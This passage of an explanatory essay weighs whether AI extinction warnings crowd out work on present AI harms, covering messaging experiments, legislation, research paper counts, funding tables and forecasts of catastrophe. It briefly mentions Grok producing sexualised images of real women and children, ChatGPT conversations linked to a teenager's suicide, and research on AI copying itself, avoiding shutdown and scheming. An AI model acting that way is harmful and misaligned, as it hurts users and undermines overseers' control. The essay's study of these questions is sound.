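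The experiments therefore count against the idea that reading about extinction makes other harms look trivial, though they tested the effect of a few minutes of reading, not years of coverage. Rating scales also let people worry about everything at once, whereas legislators have to choose which bills get a hearing and funders have to choose which grants to refuse. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may take the place of one about biased software, but Hoes and Gilardi could not detect this effect because they gave people headlines without taking any away. They also asked about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, which is closer to what critics care about, but the paper's main text does not report the results.

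A much smaller survey suggests that concern about one danger can increase concern about another. Friedrich surveyed 82 students in 2023 for *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, a four-week course project. Students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias, with a modest correlation of .28. Students asked about safety first then expressed more support for policies against bias (β = .23, a small effect), but asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for safety.

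That result could easily be due to chance. Friedrich compared three attitudes in two directions, and six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result even if there were no real effects. The survey is better evidence that the two concerns are compatible than that one causes the other.

### Which warnings make people act

If extinction crowded out other worries, it would presumably be good at getting people's attention. Campaigners who have tested it find the opposite.

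*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and chose which message in each set would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

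The method ranks messages against each other, so one had to come last, and nobody in the study signed anything. The wording also matters, since one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the results for the whole mental-health theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at a think tank. They want laws against catastrophic risks and see concern about jobs and children as the way to win support for those laws, so the result suits their strategy. But they say that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act, which makes them unlikely to have rigged the test against such warnings.

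*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial in which the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms in March 2026, then measured their willingness to act. Extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

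Google searches fit the same pattern, in that a present harm led more people to look up AI regulation than extinction warnings had. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first international summit on AI safety. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old Californian had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

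Extinction warnings have therefore probably not taken over the public's attention. But *Nature*'s complaint was partly about who gets to advise governments, and the warnings can still impress a prime minister even if they don't interest voters.

### A snapshot from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence about institutions from Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. In late 2023 he looked for signs that that year's spring publicity about extinction risk had hurt work on present harms. He considered five kinds of evidence and called each weak on its own.

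Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference. Grunewald also found that Google search interest in most present harms, and in the researchers who study them, had held steady or grown. On Twitter, critics of the industry such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers faster than before. Large foundations were still funding the critics' side of the field.

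Finally, he compared the AI debate with environmentalism, where few people complain that climate change distracts from air pollution or habitat loss. He gave this comparison little weight, because hardly any environmentalists care about present damage but doubt future damage, whereas many critics of AI care about its present harms and doubt the future ones.

Grunewald also tried to estimate causal effects from the search data. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical weekly or daily swing), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Interest in "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, a small but statistically significant drop. Most other effects were not statistically significant. The estimates assume that no outside event affected both sets of searches, which he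 admits is untrue.

His survey's best evidence for distraction is the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable as long as somebody does address bias and misinformation.

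This evidence covers only a few months in 2023, too short a time for most budgets or laws to change. Some of it is also out of date, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, ending both its protections against discrimination and its reporting rules for powerful models.

### What legislators did next

To show that extinction warnings displaced a law, critics would need to identify a measure against a present harm that legislators dropped or weakened, and give good reason to think the warnings were the cause. Laws passed since 2023 make this difficult.

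The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. It has not yet passed a law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Nearly every state has legislated against sexual deepfakes, while California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers. California passed its frontier law, SB 53, in the same session as a law on companion chatbots, so passing one did not stop legislators from passing the other.

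*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated. The committee said these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

Politicians who take up extinction can also pursue other concerns about AI. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes a bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders had already published a report on the jobs AI could eliminate and called for a halt to new data centres.

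The European Union is a harder test, because its AI Act covers both present harms and catastrophic risks. Since August 2025 the Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, including a duty to assess the most capable ones for severe risks such as loss of control. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, are its main protection against discrimination and were due to start in August 2026.

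An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the EU's main rules on AI discrimination to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's rules on catastrophic risk therefore apply while its main rules on discrimination are delayed, as the Distraction Argument predicts.

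But the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because technical standards were late and because, out of concern for competitiveness, it wanted to reduce costs for European companies. Neither reason had anything to do with extinction. The high-risk duties had also survived the first major wave of extinction warnings. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023, and three months later negotiators agreed on an Act that included those duties.

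The same amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Politicians had pressed for it after users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The scandal had visible victims and led to a law within a year. Discrimination by hiring software rarely causes such a scandal, because most rejected applicants never learn that software was involved. This discrimination may compete for legislators' time more with other present harms than with extinction warnings.

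### A British institute drops bias

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the strongest candidate for a case in which extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms. When the institute was founded in November 2023, the government promised that it would study everything from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on "the most serious risks", such as AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

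This is close to what critics predicted. A government body responsible for both present harms and catastrophic risks dropped a well-documented present harm on the grounds that other risks were more serious. A single institute has limited staff and money, so the usual reply that people can worry about two things at once is weaker here.

There are three reasons to doubt that the change was a victory for extinction warnings. The institute gained a new team to study criminal misuse, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms too. The announcement also came days after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, attacked heavy regulation of AI, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. A wish to please the American administration, which was hostile to work on bias, explains the change at least as well as fear of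 extinction does. Finally, the institute existed largely because of that fear. Without the warnings of 2023, there might have been no institute to study bias, although the government might then have spent the money on bias elsewhere.

In the United States, official support for AI safety and AI fairness weakened at the same time. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the federal standards agency had removed both terms from its instructions to outside researchers working with the AI Safety Institute, and had told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

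No measure against a present harm has yet met the standard for displacement, but displacement would often leave no trace, because officials don't usually record the bills they had no time to draft. The British case is the one that documents could settle. If minutes or staffing records showed that ministers moved people from work on bias to work on loss of control because they feared extinction, critics would have their first clear example.

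## What does the AI safety field study and fund?

Research and funding are easier to trace than legislators' time, because researchers publish their papers and many donors publish their grants. These records make it possible to measure how much of the field's effort is devoted to the risk of catastrophe and how much to the harm AI already does.

Silva and Oduro, who think safety researchers ignore harm to Black people, did the largest count of papers. They collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used a language model to pick out likely safety or ethics papers from the titles and abstracts. A second, more detailed pass confirmed 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, and recorded their subjects, methods and any harm to people that the authors mentioned.

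The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), just ahead of ethics, which had 1,213. Ethics output nearly quadrupled over the same years, and its share stayed between about 5% and 7%. At the seven technical conferences alone, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025. Safety may have drawn some researchers away from ethics there, or other subjects may have grown faster.

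### Mostly work on how models behave

Three subjects account for 72% of the safety papers. The table shows them alongside the subjects most closely tied to catastrophe.

| Main subject | What the researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find ways of making it misbehave | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as its developers intend | 398 |
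| Scalable oversight | Look for ways to supervise systems too capable for people to check directly | 113 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of how ideal agents reason and choose | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | Test whether a model deceives people or hides its aims | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measure whether a model could, say, help someone build a weapon | 11 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 2 |
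| Biorisk | Study how AI could help cause a biological disaster | 1 |

The last four subjects account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Adding scalable oversight, agent foundations and three papers on deliberately misaligned test models raises the share only to about 8%. Agent foundations, the subject closest to Yudkowsky's early theoretical work, produced roughly six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 18% to less than 1% because thousands of engineers joined the field.

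Most published safety research is engineering work on the behaviour of language models. Few papers at these conferences discuss extinction, contrary to critics' picture of a field absorbed in doomsday, and few discuss the people AI already harms, such as rejected job applicants. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The figure is 22% for red-teaming and 2% for interpretability.

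The gap between 11% and 78% is less striking than it looks, because Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, which almost guaranteed a high figure for ethics. They also did not count abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk, so a paper on stopping a plague that could kill millions might count as not mentioning harm to people. The 11% measures how often safety researchers discuss social harms, and is weak evidence of how much they care about people.

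Their figures on methods are harder to dismiss. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated scores, such as the share of attacks a model resists. Only 1.1% include a study of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.4% include an audit of a system, compared with 4.9%. Researchers who test only models are unlikely to discover how a product affects its users.

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Some of the research missing from these papers is about safety tools themselves. Several teams found that toxic-language filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English, and all of them presented this as an ethics problem. Silva and Oduro recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its field, so their definitions cannot have produced that result.

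### What the count leaves out

The definition of safety matters more than any other choice in the study. Silva and Oduro used a narrow one, based on the policies of frontier developers, and put general work on reliability in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller used a broader one. Silva and Oduro classed as safety only 27% of the 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller had put in that class. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so the definition of ethics seems to be more settled than that of safety.

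In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a third definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. Under that definition, two-thirds of the papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed would be about the harms that ethics researchers study, and the charge that the field neglects those harms would fail. But changing the definition would not move any researchers or money to different work. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because companies act on it.

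The papers were classified only by their abstracts, which can leave out a researcher's motives. Someone who studies the inside of a language model may hope to eventually catch a deceptive superintelligence, but mention only the model's internal workings in the abstract. Each paper was also assigned only one main subject. For both reasons, the count of 28 papers is a minimum, even for these ten conferences.

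Much of the research on catastrophe also appears in preprints, journals, workshops and company reports, which Silva and Oduro left out. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own outside the universities, which freed them from academia's burdens but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. METR published its time horizons, AISI its hacking test and Anthropic its incident reviews in their own reports. Conference papers show what academic reviewers accept, but they are a poor guide to what the best-known safety organisations work on.

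### What company policies cover

Frontier developers' policies are much closer to the critics' picture. Many publish a safety framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches one. For example, if tests showed that a model could give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards before release.

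According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks focus on the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants would not trigger any of the measures promised in those frameworks.

They name two companies as exceptions, neither of which makes the most capable models. The chipmaker Nvidia lists "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. The Canadian developer Cohere covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory results.

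There are reasons to leave discrimination out of these frameworks. A threshold suits a danger that arrives with a new ability, whereas discrimination builds up over many small decisions and has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. Laws against discrimination also apply whatever a company's framework contains, and developers can test for bias under other policies. But a company can include discrimination, as Nvidia does. If a framework leaves it out, even strong evidence of bias does not oblige the developer to hold back a model, whereas evidence that the model helps with weapons would.

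Silva and Oduro also argue that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and that these tests then influence which research gets funded and published. Their own count offers little support for the second claim, because only 11 conference papers in six years were mainly about dangerous-capability tests, even though these tests are central to the frameworks.

### How the field grew

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe the people behind this research as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace this community to the early 2000s and to three overlapping interests: effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk.

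They use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how the field recruits. She joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about the future of AI. She wants to do as much good as possible, so she takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings, she reads research on the same forums about how to make the models safer. Her social life, career and sources of information now all come from one community.

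Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that hold the community together. Forums and career advice bring people in, forecasting gives them a common sense of urgency, research papers turn their worries into technical problems, and prize competitions pay newcomers to work on those problems. Funding sped up this work in 2022, when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, backed a large grant programme called the Future Fund. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt later that year, but the community kept growing.

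Such a group risks no longer hearing from anyone who disagrees. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn of an intellectual monoculture, in which people rely heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document their work and share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check it. This is a good remedy even if the community's beliefs are right, as a close-knit group's can be. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine the AI ethics community in the same depth, so their study cannot show that safety researchers are more insular than ethics researchers.

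Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship allows a rough comparison of the safety and ethics fields. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. To test whether this separation could be due to chance, they kept the co-author network fixed, shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random and measured again. The real network was more divided than chance would explain.

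They also counted the steps between researchers. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two who share a co-author are two steps apart. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, a moderate difference.

Within each field, five steps connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Safety researchers therefore form the tighter cluster, as Ahmed and colleagues' description would suggest. But ethics researchers are slightly harder to connect to one another than to safety researchers, so it is misleading to describe the two fields as equally closed.

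Roytburg and Miller's most dramatic finding, which suggests that a handful of people hold the safety and ethics fields together, is their weakest. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but their results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people carry most of the connections in this network however its members are labeled, so the concentration has little to do with the dispute between the fields.

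### Who pays for safety research

AI safety funding focuses on catastrophe much more than the field's papers do. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform that also makes grants, lists thirteen funders whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

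| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Commitments, some of which cover several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate for its "AI resilience" work, which includes AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target for money it directs on behalf of donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit for all its focus areas |
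| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | A target for money pooled from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mainly grants recommended in one round |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | A mixture of grants made and estimates |

These totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another, and several of the 2026 figures are plans that may not be carried out. The 2025 total is probably too low because it omits Astralis. Still, the totals would show growth after any plausible correction.

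Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates the list. Its own count is narrower than Manifund's and covers technical safety research, security, and the training and recruitment of researchers. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

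Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is helping to fund another fund on Manifund's list. The field therefore depends on one couple even more than the table suggests, and if they have misjudged the risk, much of its budget will reflect that error.

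Coefficient's largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient also recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on control. Yet Silva and Oduro found only two conference papers mainly about control in six years, so conference papers can be a very poor guide to the field's priorities.

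Interpretability, the most popular subject at the conferences, shows the opposite mismatch. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that it attracted only about $1 million in grants but about 37 times the scientific attention that this sum would predict. Companies and universities probably pay for much of the work from their own budgets, which no list of grants would include.

In September 2026, Coefficient invited people to found new safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million each. Manifund notes that it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, which would exclude, for example, a group that audits hiring software.

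BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports, continues the recruitment that Ahmed and colleagues described. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totalling about $9 million, an average of about $7,000 each. It offers up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to safety or biosecurity full-time.

### Who pays for work on present harms

The largest comparable commitment on the other side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. The programme averages $100 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026.

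Even this $500 million total includes work outside what ethics researchers do, such as protecting artists' work and improving the use of AI in schools. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists an early grant of $2 million to the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the industry, for work on national security and AI. Much of the $500 million will pass through the foundations' separate programmes. The coalition's shared fund has started small. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million set aside for an open call.

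The ratio of $1.85 billion to $100 million, more than eighteen to one, is not a reliable measure of the balance between the two fields, because Manifund tries to list every significant safety funder, whereas Humanity AI is a single coalition. Ethics researchers published almost as many conference papers as safety researchers in 2025, so they must have other funding, most likely from universities and research councils. Even if philanthropic funding for work on present harms were five times the $100 million, safety would still have more than three times as much.

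The funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics does not show that safety work took money from ethics work. Coefficient's other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so if Tuna and Moskovitz stopped worrying about AI, they would probably fund mosquito nets before audits of hiring software. People at risk of malaria may therefore have the strongest complaint about the size of the AI budget.

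### Governments and companies

Government spending is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government spending overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes and research programmes. The surge in donations since then may have reversed that. Some funds also combine public and private money. AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, has backing from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities, so not all of it is British government spending. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering university teams about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control and reliability.

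Companies' outside grants are small compared with their sales. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports a little over $5 million for 11 projects, including monitors for scheming and a way to detect biological threats. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers set up in 2023, now seems to be winding down. Nvidia has promised British safety and security researchers computing time, rather than cash, that it values at $250 million over five years. Frontier developers' spending on their own safety teams would be the most important figure, but they do not publish it in a comparable form. Investors, who will expect a profit, have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

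Far more money could come from the AI boom. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two companies' stock market listings. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, worth perhaps $70 billion, to a fund for the public benefit. The fund does not have to spend the money on safety.

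Such sums would make the field's income depend on the value of the companies it is supposed to scrutinise. A researcher whose salary comes from Anthropic shares has a reason to hesitate before calling for a law that would halve the share price. Some funders have tried to avoid this. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient invests in an AI company, it and its main donors' foundation give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so they gain nothing if the company does well.

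## How should an uncertain catastrophe be weighed against documented harm?

People who pay for safety research are trying to prevent a disaster that has not happened, while fraud and sexual deepfakes already have victims. Whether they spend their money well depends on how bad each harm is, how likely it is and how much the spending would reduce it. Present harms certainly exist, but their size is hard to establish.

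### What people have counted

Fraud has the best official statistics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. The total excludes losses that victims never reported and includes crimes that did not involve AI.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures that Grok produced over 11 days around New Year 2026. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. It could not tell how many showed real people who had not consented.

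Discrimination often leaves no record, so researchers test for it. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three language models CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. The result is good evidence that those models were biased, but it doesn't show how many people were denied a job because of it.

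In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was over a million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress even without a chatbot, and some may have found ChatGPT helpful.

The documented harms can't be added together because they are measured in different units: dollars, images, test results and users. Comparing them with a catastrophe requires estimating how much of each harm AI causes, then judging how bad the harms are relative to each other.

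### How likely is a catastrophe?

Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", run from almost nothing to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two newer figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These numbers are hard to compare because their time frames and conditions differ.

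In surveys and forecasting exercises, everyone answers the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a smaller 2023 exercise for people who disagreed sharply. The institute's newest figures come from an expert panel in May and June 2026.

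| Respondents | Year | Outcome caused by AI | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical forecasters | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
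| Concerned forecasters | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The researchers disagreed widely. Their median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question's wording also affected the answers. Another group, asked about extinction or disempowerment specifically because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10%, although this outcome is part of the broader one and so cannot be more likely. The share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, and this small rise probably doubled the median because people choose round numbers. The 2024 survey described earlier found a similar share.

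Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply, so the answers may not be typical. The tournament also included superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting records, not their knowledge of AI.

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. The two groups argued for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but Karger and colleagues found that neither group materially changed the other's mind. Rose Hadshar reports a similar gap on a less extreme outcome, AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100, which superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance and specialists 12%.

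Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Superforecasters therefore don't deserve special trust on AI. But over all 38 resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was not clearly related to their views on existential risk.

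### Why the two sides stayed apart

The 2023 exercise brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned specialists to find the source of the disagreement. The organisers found the concerned group through staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, so that group's 20% is not a typical expert's view.

After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, so unfamiliarity with AI safety is a poor explanation for their scepticism. It might explain some scepticism elsewhere, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about the field's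 main ideas.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but even that answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations would move them. The exercise predates the shutdown experiments and hacking incidents described earlier, so the sceptics' 0.12% estimate may be out of date.

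The groups agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. They differed most on timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450.

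The definition also widened the gap. A collapse counted as unrecoverable only if it lasted at least a million years. When the organisers asked instead whether more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That is a ratio of about 30, compared with almost 170 under the stricter definition.

### What the newest forecasts add

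The 2026 panel's figures depend on how fast AI improves. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. If these two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, the risk by 2100 would be 6%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a worse outcome, human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

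Smaller disasters look much more likely than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put it at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. People who disagree about extinction mostly agree about these smaller disasters, but weighing only documented harm against possible extinction leaves them out.

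Definitions can also make forecasts sound more alarming than they are. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", so $100 billion in fraud losses would qualify even if nobody died.

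Chatbots' answers give a misleading impression of consensus on a question that divides people. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the main question from the 2023 survey to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect their training data, which may include the surveys themselves.

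### Which average?

Someone who thinks the sceptics and the concerned group are equally likely to be right has to combine their estimates of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that ordinary averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, because the highest ones dominate. He estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. His figure fairly describes a typical estimate. But for someone who gives each group's figure a 50% chance of being right, the ordinary average determines the expected number of deaths, because most of those deaths would come from the case where the risk is 20%. The choice of average alone can therefore change the result more than sixfold.

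### An expected-value example

An expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 82 million, which is higher than most estimates of the deaths in the Second World War. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on longtermism.

The benefit of an effort to prevent the catastrophe also depends on how much of the risk it removes. The table compares an effort that removes a thousandth of the risk, for example by reducing it from 1% to 0.999%, with one that removes a millionth.

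| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by removing a thousandth of the risk | Expected lives saved by removing a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | 820,000 | 820 |
| 1% | 82 million | 82,000 | 82 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 8,200 | 8.2 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 820 | 0.82 |
| 0.001% | 82,000 | 82 | 0.08 |

Suppose the effort costs $1 billion and the risk is 1%. If the effort removes a thousandth of that risk, it costs about $12,000 per expected life saved. This is more than the roughly $5,000 that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for the best malaria programmes, but cheap by the standards of rich countries. If the effort removes a millionth of the risk, it costs about $12 million per expected life saved, close to the most that American regulators usually require anyone to spend to prevent one death.

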